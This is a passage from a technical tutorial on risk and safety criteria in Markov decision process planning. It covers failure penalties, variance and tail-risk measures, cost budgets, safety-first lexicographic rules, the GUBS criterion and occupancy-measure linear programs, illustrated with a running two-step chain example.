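A natural reply is that anyone who chooses between these policies implicitly sets a penalty for failure, measured in units of return, even if the two numbers are listed in separate columns. Someone who prefers quick-careful to careful-careful accepts an extra 0.1 of failure probability for 1.2 more return, so their penalty is at most 12. If they also reject quick-quick, which offers another 0.45 of return for another 0.045 of failure probability, their penalty is at least 10.

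The reply holds for that choice but not for every choice. Preferring careful-careful shows only that the penalty for an explosion is at least 12, which also fits someone who would not accept any risk of an explosion for any amount of yield. Preferring careful-quick to careful-careful implies a penalty of at most 10, while preferring it to quick-careful implies a penalty of at least 14, so no single penalty fits both preferences. Yet careful-quick is a reasonable choice for an operator who has promised to keep failures to 5% and must commit to one deterministic policy.

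Someone who judges policies by expected utility, the average value of their outcomes, can extend the reply. Each run either fails or does not, so the average is linear in the probability of each outcome. On this view, raising the probability of failure from 5% to 6% does as much expected harm as raising it from 4% to 5%, and the operator's limit needs a separate justification, such as a licence that depends on it. This argument supports using a constant penalty for failure, but it does not help anyone decide how large the penalty should be.

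A single score also hides information from readers who would weight failure differently. At λ = 11, a score of 5.1 could belong to a plant that never explodes and has an expected return of 5.1, or to one that explodes in a tenth of runs and has an expected return of 6.2. Reporting V and ρ separately lets readers apply their own λ.

### Paying to give up

Kolobov and colleagues argue that a finite penalty for failure suits some problems. They imagine someone with an expensive ticket for a concert in another city who remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the traveller may miss the connection and the concert. Since missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, they consider the regular flight the rational choice. For an ascent of Mount Everest, where failure may kill the climbers, they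 use an infinite penalty instead, which amounts to giving safety strict priority.

Their finite-penalty model is fSSPUDE, a stochastic shortest path problem with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty. Every action has a cost, and the agent minimises the expected total. The obvious version charges a penalty D when the agent enters a dead end and then ends the run. However, the dead ends aren't known in advance, and a state from which the agent can still reach the goal may have an expected cost higher than D.

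To show the second difficulty, Kolobov and colleagues describe a state s with a single action, which leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The action costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost from s is then

J(s) = ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

For example, if D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the state has an expected cost of 100.01. A planner would rank a dead end, which costs 100, above this state, which has a 1% chance of success.

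They add that a larger D does not resolve the paradox, because s always costs ε more than a dead end. This is true only because the action's cost in their example grows with D. If that cost stays at 1.01 and D rises to 200, s costs 199.01, less than a dead end. s costs more than a dead end only while the action's cost exceeds εD. But for any D, some MDPs contain states like s.

The preference is less irrational than it looks. When D is 100, a 1% chance of escaping the penalty reduces the expected penalty by 1, but the action costs 1.01. Being in s is therefore slightly worse than being in the dead end, because the agent in s has to take an action with an expected net loss of 0.01.

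The repair is to let the agent decline the bet. In any state, it may pay D and give up, which ends the run. Kolobov and colleagues change the equation for the lowest expected cost accordingly:

J(s) = min{D, min over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]}

where C(s, a) is the cost of the action. No state can now cost more than D, so s costs 100, the same as a dead end. The same effect comes from adding an action to every state that leads to the goal with certainty and costs D. Every state then has a sure route to the goal, and standard shortest-path methods apply again. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adopts this extra action for agents that learn as they go, for whom it serves as a way to reset after getting stuck.

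The cap also removes the need to list the dead ends beforehand. Value iteration keeps raising the cost of a dead end until it reaches D. If each step there costs 1 and the calculation starts from 0, this takes D updates, which could be slow when D is large. Kolobov and colleagues raised D from 500 to 500 million on 21 planning problems, and the running time changed by a factor of at most 1.5, because the program identified most dead ends and immediately set their cost to D. Without the estimates that made this possible, the running time grew by orders of magnitude.

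An agent that waits forever at no cost has a total cost of 0, which is less than the cap D, so it has no reason to give up or head for the goal. The model excludes this case by requiring every policy that might never reach the goal to have infinite expected cost before the cap is applied.

The two-step chain fits this model if we leave out the reward of 10 and keep only the action costs. Careful-careful then costs 5, careful-quick costs 4 + 0.05D, quick-careful 2.8 + 0.1D and quick-quick 1.9 + 0.145D. When D is below about 2.2, the agent gives up immediately. Above that, quick-quick is best until D reaches 20, quick-careful is best between 20 and 22, and careful-careful is best above 22. These thresholds are 10 higher than the ones for λ because D also has to include the missing goal reward.

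The agent must actually be able to give up. The concertgoer can stay at home, but a pilot in a storm cannot simply stop flying, so the cap would change the planner's calculations but not what happens to the pilot. The extra action also leads to the goal state in the modified MDP, so a goal probability calculated from that model would count giving up as success. To find the true probability, one has to count giving up separately from reaching the goal.

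Geibel and Wysotzki's first objection also applies to D. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the two actions tie, and a planner may return either. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they prove that every sufficiently large D gives the same best policies as the infinite penalty. Otsubo sets a limit on the failure probability instead, citing its unclear relationship to D.

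### Spread and worst cases

Other single scores are based on how the return varies from run to run, without regard to failure states. These scores, often called "risk-sensitive", are common in finance and control. They suit an investor who cares about how large and how predictable the return is. In an MDP with failure states, however, they can rank a policy that always fails above one that nearly always succeeds.

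To see this in the chain, add a "crash" action to s0, which costs 1 and always leads to failure. Its return is −1 in every run, so its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0. Under quick-careful, the return is 7 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The mean is 6.2 and the variance is

0.9 × (7 − 6.2)² + 0.1 × (−1 − 6.2)² = 5.76.

Ranking policies by variance alone puts certain failure level with careful-careful and ahead of quick-careful. A high variance does not imply a high probability of failure either. A policy that always reaches the goal but earns 0 or 20 with equal probability has a variance of 100.

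The table compares variance with three other measures. The worst case is the lowest possible return. Exponential utility is (1/β) log E[e^{βR}], where R is the return; a negative β gives extra weight to low returns, and the table uses β = −1. The last column is conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst 10% of runs.

| Policy | ρ | Variance | Worst case | Exponential utility | Average of worst 10% |
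|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| careful-quick | 0.05 | 4.75 | −4 | −1.01 | 1 |
| quick-careful | 0.1 | 5.76 | −1 | 1.30 | −1 |
| quick-quick | 0.145 | 10.78 | −2 | 0.50 | −1.45 |
| crash | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All of these measures rank careful-careful first except variance, which ties it with crashing. Below first place, the rankings have little to do with failure. The worst-case column puts careful-quick last, below even crashing, which always fails. This is because careful-quick has lost 4 by the time it fails in s1, while crashing loses only 1. Exponential utility also ranks careful-quick slightly below crashing.

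A common compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, V. The resulting score, V − k × variance, is higher for crashing than for quick-careful when k is greater than 1.25.

The worst-case measure does not weight outcomes by their probability. If each careful action fails one time in a thousand, the worst return of careful-careful falls from 5 to −5, and the policy with the best worst case is to crash at once. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) say in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that the worst-case criterion is typically too restrictive. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, every policy has the same worst case, so the criterion cannot distinguish between them.

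A variant by Heger, which Geibel and Wysotzki describe, ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below some level α. With α = 0.12, it ignores the failures of quick-careful but not those of quick-quick, so it gives quick-careful a value of 7, the highest of the five. Here it acts like a 12% limit on the failure probability, but only because every failed run in the chain has a lower return than every successful one.

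The average return of the worst 10% of runs stops changing with the failure probability once that probability reaches 10%. Quick-careful and crashing both score −1, because the worst tenth of their runs are all failures with that return. Adding a penalty for failure would lower both scores equally, so they would still tie. Averaging over a larger share of the runs would separate the two scores, and averaging over all the runs gives the expected return.

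These results depend on applying the measures to the return. Applied to a signal that marks failure, some of them work well. Recall the cost C from the calculation of ρ, which is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Then

E[e^{βC}] = 1 + ρ(e^β − 1),

which for positive β rises whenever ρ rises, so it ranks policies exactly as the failure probability does. Variance still fails this test. The variance of C is ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0 both for a policy that never fails and for one that always does.

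Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an exponential measure in this way to guarantee safety. They design a cost that is high in every unsafe state, so that a system whose expected future cost is below some level ξ̄ must be in a safe state. Let X be the expected future cost from the next state, which is uncertain because of noise and an imperfect model. The quantity e^{β(X − ξ̄)} is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever X exceeds ξ̄, so its average is at least as large as the probability of that happening. If the exponential measure of X never exceeds a lower level ξ, the probability of leaving the safe region in one step is at most

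δ = e^{−β(ξ̄ − ξ)}.

With β = 2 and a margin of 3 between the two levels, δ is about 0.0025. The probability of staying in the region for K steps is at least (1 − δ)^K, so the guarantee weakens over time, falling to about 0.78 after 100 steps. A larger β gives a smaller δ but makes the condition harder to meet, and in the limit the condition has to hold in the worst case.

### Turning a cost limit into a failure state

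Measures of spread cannot replace ρ, but a failure probability can answer many questions about the spread of costs. To use it this way, the modeller counts a run as failed if its total cost exceeds a limit.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) illustrates this with an employee's journey to work. The car has the lowest expected time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. The train takes 37 minutes with probability 0.9. If it is late, it arrives within another 3 minutes with probability 0.9. An employee who waits for it therefore gets to work within 40 minutes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The train suits an employee who wants to be at work within 40 minutes on at least 95% of days, even though the car is faster on average.

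The original MDP's states include the employee's location but not whether the journey has taken more than 40 minutes so far. Randour and colleagues add the total cost so far, v, to each state s, so each new state is a pair (s, v). Once the total exceeds the limit ℓ, the exact amount no longer matters, and v takes a single value meaning "over the limit". If the modeller treats the pairs with that value as failure states, the probability of exceeding the limit is the failure probability of the new MDP, and all the earlier methods for calculating it apply.

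A simple cost limit would count a run in which a robot falls down the stairs on its first step as a success, because the run has a very low total cost. Randour and colleagues avoid this by giving an infinite total cost to every run that never reaches the goal.

In the chain, suppose the actions may cost at most 4 in total, and exceeding that counts as a failure alongside the original failure state. Careful-careful costs 5, so it now always fails. The safest of the four policies is careful-quick, which costs 4 and fails in 5% of runs. The state s1 also splits in two, according to the cost so far. If that cost is 3, the agent must be quick to stay within the limit, but if it is 1, the agent can be careful. Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham point out in *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs* that an agent can take riskier actions while its accumulated cost is small but should avoid them near the limit. Such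 a policy would depend on the past in the original MDP, but it is stationary in the new one, where they prove that a stationary deterministic policy is always enough to maximise the probability of staying within the limit.

Hou and colleagues record the unspent budget θ instead of the amount spent. The highest probability of reaching the goal within budget then satisfies

P(s, θ) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) P(s′, θ − c)

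where c is the cost of the move. P is 1 at the goal if θ is not negative, and 0 in any state if it is. Their small example has five states and one action in each, and the agent reaches the goal eventually with certainty. It may have to go round a loop several times first, though, and with a budget of 6 its probability of arriving in time is only 1/6.

#### The number of states

This method makes the MDP much larger. If all costs are whole numbers and the budget is θ₀, each original state becomes θ₀ + 1 states, one for each amount of budget the agent may have left. In the five-state example, a budget of 6 gives 35 pairs of state and remaining budget, although the agent can reach only nine of them from the start without overspending.

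The growth is more serious in larger problems. Hou and colleagues generated random MDPs with 10,000 states and costs between 0 and 100, and set the budget to the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. One of their algorithms, which looks only at pairs the agent can reach from the start, divided those pairs into about 28.7 million groups of one or more. Raising the budget by half increased the number of groups to 45.8 million.

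These MDPs are still solvable because costs are never negative, so the budget never goes up. The algorithm can process the pairs with the least budget left first, then use those results for the others. With the larger budget, the three methods that Hou and colleagues introduced took between 15 and 28 seconds, while ordinary value iteration took 941 seconds.

The number of levels depends as much on the precision of the costs as on the size of the budget. A budget of 500 euros gives 501 levels if every cost is a whole number of euros, but 50,001 if costs are in cents. The modeller can round costs to reduce the number of levels. Rounding every cost up is safe, because a run that stays within the limit on the rounded costs also stays within it on the true costs.

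According to Randour and colleagues, deciding whether some policy reaches a target with at least a given probability takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. With a cost limit, the time also grows with the value of the limit, so adding one digit to the limit can make the problem ten times as large. They cite a proof that the problem with a cost limit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A method that avoids this growth in all cases is therefore unlikely to exist.

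For a fixed policy, calculating the failure probability for every limit gives the full distribution of the total cost, from which variance, worst case and tail averages all follow. Even the expected cost is a sum of failure probabilities when costs are whole numbers:

E[total cost] = P(cost > 0) + P(cost > 1) + P(cost > 2) + …

Under quick-careful, the actions cost 1 in total if the first step fails and 3 otherwise. Their expected total cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, the same as in the finite-penalty model.

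## What happens if safety always comes before return?

If the penalty for failure is finite, a large enough gain in return can justify a higher chance of failure. To rule out that exchange, a planner can first find the policies with the greatest probability of reaching the goal, then choose the one with the highest expected return among them. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, where later letters matter only when the earlier ones are equal.

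In the two-step chain, careful-careful is the only policy that reaches the goal with certainty, so the planner chooses it regardless of its return. Costs matter only when policies tie for the highest goal probability. If s0 had another safe action that cost 4 instead of 3, two policies would have a goal probability of 1, and the planner would choose the one with a total cost of 5 over the one with a total cost of 6.

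### Maximising the probability of reaching the goal

Planners call the first stage MAXPROB. It ignores costs and looks for a policy that reaches the goal from state s with the highest achievable probability, P\*(s). Value iteration combined with trap removal finds P\*.

MAXPROB and minimising ρ can select different policies. If each careful action fails one time in a thousand, waiting in s0 forever still has the lowest ρ, but MAXPROB selects careful-careful, which reaches the goal with probability 0.998.

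MAXPROB also treats every way of missing the goal alike. In the Everest example from Kolobov and colleagues, a party that turns back and a party that dies both miss the summit, so MAXPROB ranks a 1% chance of the summit and a 99% chance of death above a safe return. "Safety first" therefore describes MAXPROB well only if all failures to reach the goal are about equally bad.

The modeller can fix the Everest example by adding a second goal state in which the climbers come back safely. Alternatively, the planner could rank policies by lowest ρ, then highest probability of reaching the goal, then lowest cost. Under that order, the climbers stay home if every route has some risk.

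### Finding the cheapest of the safest policies

Kolobov and colleagues published methods for the full two-stage problem in 2012, as did Teichteil-Königsbuch. Kolobov and colleagues call their model iSSPUDE, the infinite-penalty counterpart of their finite-penalty model fSSPUDE. Teichteil-Königsbuch calls his S3P, for "stochastic safest and shortest path". In both models, the second stage minimises the average cost of the runs that reach the goal. This average excludes failed runs, so it stays finite even if cost accumulates forever in a dead end.

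To calculate this average, the planner needs the probability of each move given that the run will eventually succeed. Under a policy that achieves P\*, this is

w(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s).

The numerator is the probability of moving to s′ and then reaching the goal from there, and the denominator is the total probability of reaching the goal from s. Moves to dead ends have a weight of 0. The lowest average cost of a successful run then satisfies

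C\*(s) = min over a in A\*(s) of Σ w(s, a, s′) [c(s, a, s′) + C\*(s′)]

where c is the cost of the move and A\*(s) contains only the actions that preserve the highest goal probability, so that Σ P(s′ | s, a) P\*(s′) = P\*(s). For these actions, the weights add up to 1. For any other action they add up to less than 1, and the formula would not give a true average.

Take Teichteil-Königsbuch's example of two policies that both reach the goal with probability 0.95. The better one starts with an action that costs 1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.9, and to an intermediate state otherwise. From there, another action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time. Among successful runs, the proportion that pass through the intermediate state is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Their average cost is therefore 1 + 0.053 × 1, or about 1.05. The other policy's first action costs 2, which raises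 the average to 2.05. (The paper prints 1.85, but the fraction it gives, 1.95/0.95, is 2.05.)

Kolobov and colleagues turn these equations into an algorithm called IVI, for infinite-penalty value iteration. IVI first calculates P\*, then builds a new MDP without the dead ends, in which each state keeps only its actions in A\* and each move has probability w. The agent can reach the goal with certainty in this new MDP, so ordinary value iteration finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues also show that some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal under the two-stage rule.

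They also describe staged heuristic search, a version for problems with a known start state. It begins with optimistic estimates of both P\* and the cost, so it can skip many states.

#### Actions that never arrive

An action such as waiting can preserve the probability of reaching the goal without ever bringing the agent closer to it. In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, one such action returns the agent to the start. This action belongs to A\*, so nothing yet rules out a policy that always chooses it.

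The second stage has to exclude such a policy. If the loop costs c each time, the equation at the start state becomes

C\* = min{1.05, c + C\*}.

When c is positive, the only solution is 1.05, because going round the loop adds to the cost without making progress. If c is 0.01, value iteration starting from 0 selects the loop for about 105 rounds, until the loop's estimated cost exceeds 1.05. When c is 0, the estimate stays at 0 and the program may return the policy that never reaches the goal.

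For this reason, the convergence theorem for Teichteil-Königsbuch's algorithm, GPCI (goal-probability and -cost iteration), assumes that every move from a non-goal state has a strictly positive cost. He shows that even without this assumption, both numbers are finite for any stationary policy and some stationary policy is best, but finding that policy is difficult. Kolobov and colleagues instead rule out zero-cost loops with the infinite-cost condition from their finite-penalty model.

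### Whether failed runs should count towards the cost

Leaving out failed runs can change which policy has the lowest expected cost. Suppose an agent can take two routes to the goal. Route A costs 4 and then fails with probability 0.1. Route B costs 1, then fails with probability 0.1, and costs another 3.2 if the agent survives.

| Route | Goal probability | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run | Average cost of all runs |
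|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.9 | 4.2 | 1 | 3.88 |

The routes are equally safe, so the choice depends on the second stage. A is better under S3P and iSSPUDE because its successful runs cost 4 instead of 4.2. B is better if the second stage instead minimises the average cost of all runs. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) introduced this criterion as MCMP, short for "min-cost given max-prob". The average is finite only if a failed run stops accumulating cost once it enters a dead end.

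MCMP makes more sense for an operator who pays for every attempt. In 1,000 attempts, both routes produce about 900 successes, but A costs 4,000 in total and B costs 3,880. B is cheaper because its failures happen early, before the agent has spent much.

The average over successful runs measures only the agent's expected cost if it reaches the goal. Teichteil-Königsbuch notes that past planning competitions ranked planners partly by this average and by goal probability. The average may also suit cases where failure makes earlier costs irrelevant, as when a rover falls off a cliff and its travel time no longer matters.

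Another argument for MCMP is that a planner can write it as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which efficient software exists. Trevizan and colleagues report that their methods were up to ten times as fast as the best existing ones.

### Replacing the rule with a large penalty

A penalty for failure that is large enough should exclude every policy with less than the highest goal probability. Let policy 1 have the higher goal probability, P₁, and an expected cost of C₁ before any penalty. Policy 2 has P₂ and C₂. With a penalty of D for each run that misses the goal, policy 1 is better if

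C₁ + D(1 − P₁) < C₂ + D(1 − P₂),

which is the same as

D > (C₁ − C₂) / (P₁ − P₂).

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a largest threshold among all the pairs. Any D above this threshold gives priority to goal probability in that MDP.

Kolobov and colleagues go further and state a theorem that a large enough D gives exactly the same optimal policies as iSSPUDE. The paper gives only a proof sketch, which explains why a large penalty excludes policies with a lower goal probability but does not deal with ties. Routes A and B are a counterexample to the theorem as printed. With a penalty of D, A has an expected cost of 4 + 0.1D and B has an expected cost of 3.88 + 0.1D. B's expected cost is 0.12 lower however large D is, but iSSPUDE prefers A.

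The penalty is added to the costs of failed runs, so a large penalty leads to the MCMP choice. If the safest policies always reach the goal, there are no failed runs, so the two ways of counting costs agree. This matches a more limited result. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that a large enough penalty ranks two policies correctly if their goal probabilities differ, or if both reach the goal with certainty and their costs differ.

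#### How large is large enough?

The threshold depends on the differences between policies, which the planner usually doesn't know before solving the problem. In the original chain, a penalty λ of just over 12 makes careful-careful the best policy, but rarer failures need a larger penalty to rule them out. If the quick action in s0 failed only once in a million times, quick-careful would have a return of almost 7, 2 more than careful-careful, and the penalty would have to be about 2 million.

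Freire and Delgado prove that no fixed penalty is large enough for every MDP. A very large penalty would also cause numerical problems. Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so a program can't represent a cost difference of 1.

Even so, a guessed penalty can work well. Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 21 planning problems, six from the Exploding Blocks World domain and 15 from the Drive domain. Most had unavoidable dead ends. After inspecting the problems, they chose a penalty of 500, which gave a policy optimal under both models on every problem. Solving the finite-penalty version was also at least ten times as fast. The difference in speed was largest on problems where the agent could avoid dead ends, which are also the problems where trap removal is slowest.

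These experiments support using a large penalty as a fast approximation on problems of this kind. They don't show that a penalty of 500 would be enough on other problems, or that real problems rarely contain ties like the one between A and B.

#### Discounting as a hidden penalty

A discount factor can have the same effect as a penalty. If a dead end gives a reward of −1 per step forever, its discounted return is −1/(1 − γ), or −20 when γ is 0.95. Raising γ therefore raises the implicit penalty for failure.

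Teichteil-Königsbuch tested this on six domains, reporting one problem from each. In two, blocksworld and rectangle-tireworld, some policy reached the goal with certainty, and his algorithm, GPCI, found the same goal probability and cost as two standard methods that minimise total cost. In triangle-tireworld and exploding-blocksworld, every policy could fail, so the standard methods needed discounting to converge. They still matched GPCI when γ was above 0.95 in the first and above 0.3 in the second. Discounting worked because all the dead ends in a given problem had the same cost, but the user couldn't have known in advance what γ was needed.

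He then designed two grid problems in which dead ends had different costs. In one, a door closed permanently with probability 0.25 when the agent went through it. A closed door raised the cost of every later move, by 3 on the safest route to the goal and by only 1 on the riskier route. Even with γ above 0.99, the standard methods failed to find the highest goal probability because they took into account the lower cost of being stuck on the riskier route.

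In the other grid problem, going through a door could make the goal disappear. The two routes were equally safe, but successful runs had a lower cost on one of them. The standard methods chose the other route because its moves after the goal disappeared had lower costs. GPCI ignores what happens after success becomes impossible. It was the fastest method on both grids. The two problems show that a high discount factor does not guarantee safety, but they were designed to cause this failure, so they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

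### The price of absolute priority

Suppose the careful action in s0 gives a reward of −9 instead of −3. Careful-careful now has a return of −9 − 2 + 10 = −1, while quick-careful still has a return of 6.2 and a failure probability of 0.1. The two-stage rule still selects careful-careful, and would do so even if the careful action's reward were −9,000 or the quick action failed only once in a billion times.

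Freire and Delgado prove that there are MDPs in which following the rule increases cost by an arbitrarily large amount for an arbitrarily small increase in goal probability. They illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk any distance upstream and swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a perfectly safe bridge. Each stroke moves a swimmer one place across with probability 0.8, and otherwise the current carries them one place downstream.

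Suppose crossing takes four successful strokes. Someone who starts 20 places above the waterfall reaches it only if the current carries them down 20 times before they make the four strokes. This has a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, but the rule still requires them to walk to the bridge.

#### The continuity axiom

The rule conflicts with continuity, one of the axioms about rational preferences that expected utility theory starts from. Under this axiom, if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they must also prefer a lottery between X and Z to Y when the probability of X is close enough to 1.

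In the modified chain, let X be reaching the goal at a cost of 3, Y reaching it at a cost of 11, and Z failure. The two-stage rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. It violates continuity because it also ranks Y above every lottery between X and Z that has any chance of failure, even one in a trillion.

This also means that no utility function can reproduce the rule's preferences. If X has a utility of 1, Z has a utility of 0 and Y has a utility y between them, then a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise has an expected utility of p, which exceeds y when p is close enough to 1. The only way to prevent this is to give failure a utility of minus infinity, but then every policy with any chance of failure has the same expected utility, minus infinity.

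A defender of the rule can reject the axiom and say that no saving in cost justifies any increase in the risk to someone's life. However, most people regularly accept such increases, for example by driving to a cinema when they could watch a film at home. Someone who followed the rule consistently would also rarely consider costs, since two policies for a realistic problem seldom have exactly the same goal probability.

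A better defence is that the violation may make no difference in a particular problem. In the modified chain, any penalty above 72 also selects careful-careful, because that policy gives up 7.2 units of return to avoid a 0.1 chance of failure. Someone who thinks failure is worse than losing 72 units can use the two-stage rule without violating any axiom in that choice, and without having to state an exact penalty.

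This defence requires checking how large a penalty for failure the rule implies. For the person who has already considered swimming from 20 places upstream, choosing the bridge implies that drowning is at least as bad as walking about 10¹⁵ metres. Nobody is likely to know the river's behaviour or the bridge's safety well enough to compare risks this small. When the transition probabilities are estimates, a tiny error can make the rule select a policy with a far lower expected return.

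The priority on safety can be relaxed by treating nearly equal goal probabilities as ties, but comparing policies in pairs this way can produce a cycle. Suppose three policies have goal probabilities of 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980, each has a higher expected return than the one before, and differences below 0.006 count as ties. The 0.985 policy ranks above the 0.990 one on return, and the 0.980 policy ranks above the 0.985 one, but the 0.990 policy ranks above the 0.980 one on safety. Measuring every policy against the highest achievable goal probability avoids the cycle, and amounts to setting a limit on the probability of failure.

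### A fixed bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado propose a criterion that satisfies continuity but still ranks every successful run above every failed one. They call it GUBS, for "goals with utility-based semantics". A run with total cost C has the utility

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not.

The function u falls as the cost rises but stays between a lower and an upper limit. If the bonus K is greater than the difference between these limits, no saving in cost can make up for missing the goal in a single run. The planner then maximises the expected value of U.

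Priority between runs does not imply strict priority between policies. For example, let u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which lies between 0 and 1, and let K = 1. Suppose also that failed runs keep accumulating costs, so that their utility is 0. Leaving out the reward of 10 and counting only action costs, the policies in the chain have these expected utilities:

| Policy (s0, s1) | Careful action in s0 costs 3 | Careful action in s0 costs 9 |
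|---|---|---|
| careful-careful | **1.607** | 1.333 |
| careful-quick | 1.587 | 1.299 |
| quick-careful | 1.567 | **1.567** |
| quick-quick | 1.555 | 1.555 |

Careful-careful is best at the original cost of the careful action in s0, but quick-careful is better once that cost exceeds about 3.7. A larger bonus gives safety more weight, and with K = 4, careful-careful is best even when the action costs 9.

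Freire and Delgado also prove a limit on how much safety a lower cost can buy. Let the safer policy have goal probability P and the other P′, and let u range from 0 to 1. At worst, the safer policy's runs are so expensive that only the bonus counts, giving a utility of KP. At best, the other policy's successful runs cost nothing, giving (K + 1)P′. The riskier policy can therefore win only if

P′/P > K/(K + 1).

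With K = 1, a policy must have more than half the goal probability of a safer one to be preferred to it. With K above 89, a policy with a goal probability of 0.9 is preferred to one with 0.89, whatever their costs. The user can choose K without knowing the costs in the problem, which is an advantage over a finite penalty. But no value of K gives safety strict priority in every MDP.

#### Solving for the best policy

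Because u is curved, the best action depends on how much the agent has already spent. Suppose a safe action costs 10 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and fails with probability 0.1. With the same u and K = 1, an agent that has spent C so far should choose the safe action if

1 + e^(−0.1(C + 10)) > 0.9 × (1 + e^(−0.1(C + 1))),

which holds when C is above about 15. At that point u is already low, so the agent has little utility left to lose through further costs, but it can still gain the full bonus.

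The planner must therefore include the accumulated cost C in the state, as it must with a limit on total cost. A move that costs c then has a reward of u(C + c) − u(C), and reaching the goal adds a bonus of K. The rewards add up to u(total cost) − u(0), plus any bonus, so maximising their expected sum maximises the expected utility. Freire and Delgado calculate the values backwards from a chosen maximum cost, which makes the solution approximate.

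Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, remove this approximation for exponential u. They show how to calculate a cost level, C_max, beyond which the best policy no longer depends on the exact amount spent. Beyond C_max, the best policy maximizes goal probability first and uses expected exponential utility only to break ties. In the example above, C_max is about 15. Their algorithm solves this two-stage problem first, then works backwards from C_max to 0.

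They tested it on grid versions of the river problem in which the agent could also fall into the water while walking along the bank, so no policy was certain to reach the goal. The grids were five positions wide and either 50 or 100 long. They compared the best GUBS policy for K = 1 to a policy chosen by always putting goal probability first.

| Length of river | C_max | Safety first: goal probability, cost | GUBS: goal probability, cost |
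|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 0.921, 47.8 | 0.917, 38.7 |
| 100 | 123 | 0.961, 94.0 | 0.959, 61.6 |

The costs are averages over successful runs. On the longer river, lowering the probability of reaching the goal by 0.2 percentage points reduced the cost by about a third. Many people would accept that trade-off when planning a walk, but perhaps not if each failure were a death. The figures come from two versions of a single artificial problem, which Freire and Delgado designed to illustrate a conflict between cost and safety.

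The exact method needs a separate set of actions for each level of accumulated cost, which comes to about 61,500 entries for the longer river instead of 500. Freire and colleagues found that a policy changing its actions at only five cost levels was very close to optimal if a greedy search chose those levels. Crispino's *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* develops a heuristic search for larger problems. This search can outperform the backward calculation when the state space is very large or a good estimate is available to guide it, but otherwise the simpler backward calculation may be better. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, uses a method that samples possible runs.

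#### What the bonus assumes

Guaranteeing that success always beats failure makes the agent willing to gamble with large costs. The guarantee requires u to be bounded, but costs can grow without limit, so u has to flatten out as costs rise. With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), a certain cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, while a coin toss between costs of 0 and 20 has an expected utility of 0.57. The agent therefore chooses the coin toss, though an operator with a tight budget may well prefer the certain cost.

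Some people prefer failure to a very expensive success. For example, a traveller might rather miss a concert than hire a business jet. GUBS cannot represent this preference when K is large enough to guarantee that success takes priority over failure, so a finite penalty for failure describes the traveller better.

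## How is the best policy found when a fixed chance of failure is allowed?

An operator may accept some failures, but only up to a limit. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest return among those that respect the limit:

maximise V(s0) subject to ρ(s0) ≤ ω.

Here ω is the failure budget, the largest failure probability the operator allows. Policies within the budget are compared by return alone, and no return, however high, can make up for exceeding it.

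With ω = 0.12, quick-careful is the best deterministic policy in the two-step chain. It has a return of 6.2 and fails in 10% of runs, which leaves 0.02 of the budget unused. The agent can use the rest by sometimes being quick in s1. The best policy is quick there with probability 4/9, fails in exactly 12% of runs and has a return of 6.4.

Ordinary value iteration can't find this policy. It picks the best action in each state separately, but the risk the agent can afford in s1 depends on how much it takes in s0. Searching directly for the best action probabilities is also awkward. If the agent is quick with probability p in s0 and q in s1, then

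ρ = 0.1p + 0.05q(1 − 0.1p).

This formula multiplies p by q, so the limit is not linear in the unknowns. A longer chain would involve products of many probabilities.

### Counting actions

Planners avoid these products by changing the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. Together, these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure (many papers write "occupation measure"). Both quantities of interest are weighted sums of them:

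V = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

ρ = Σ x(s, a) f(s, a)

where r(s, a) is the average reward of the action and f(s, a) is the probability that it leads straight to failure.

The agent acts once per visit, so the total count for each state must also equal the expected number of arrivals there, plus 1 if it is the start state. This condition is linear too, so the whole problem becomes a linear program.

For the chain, let c₀ and q₀ be the expected numbers of careful and quick actions in s0, and c₁ and q₁ those in s1. The program is

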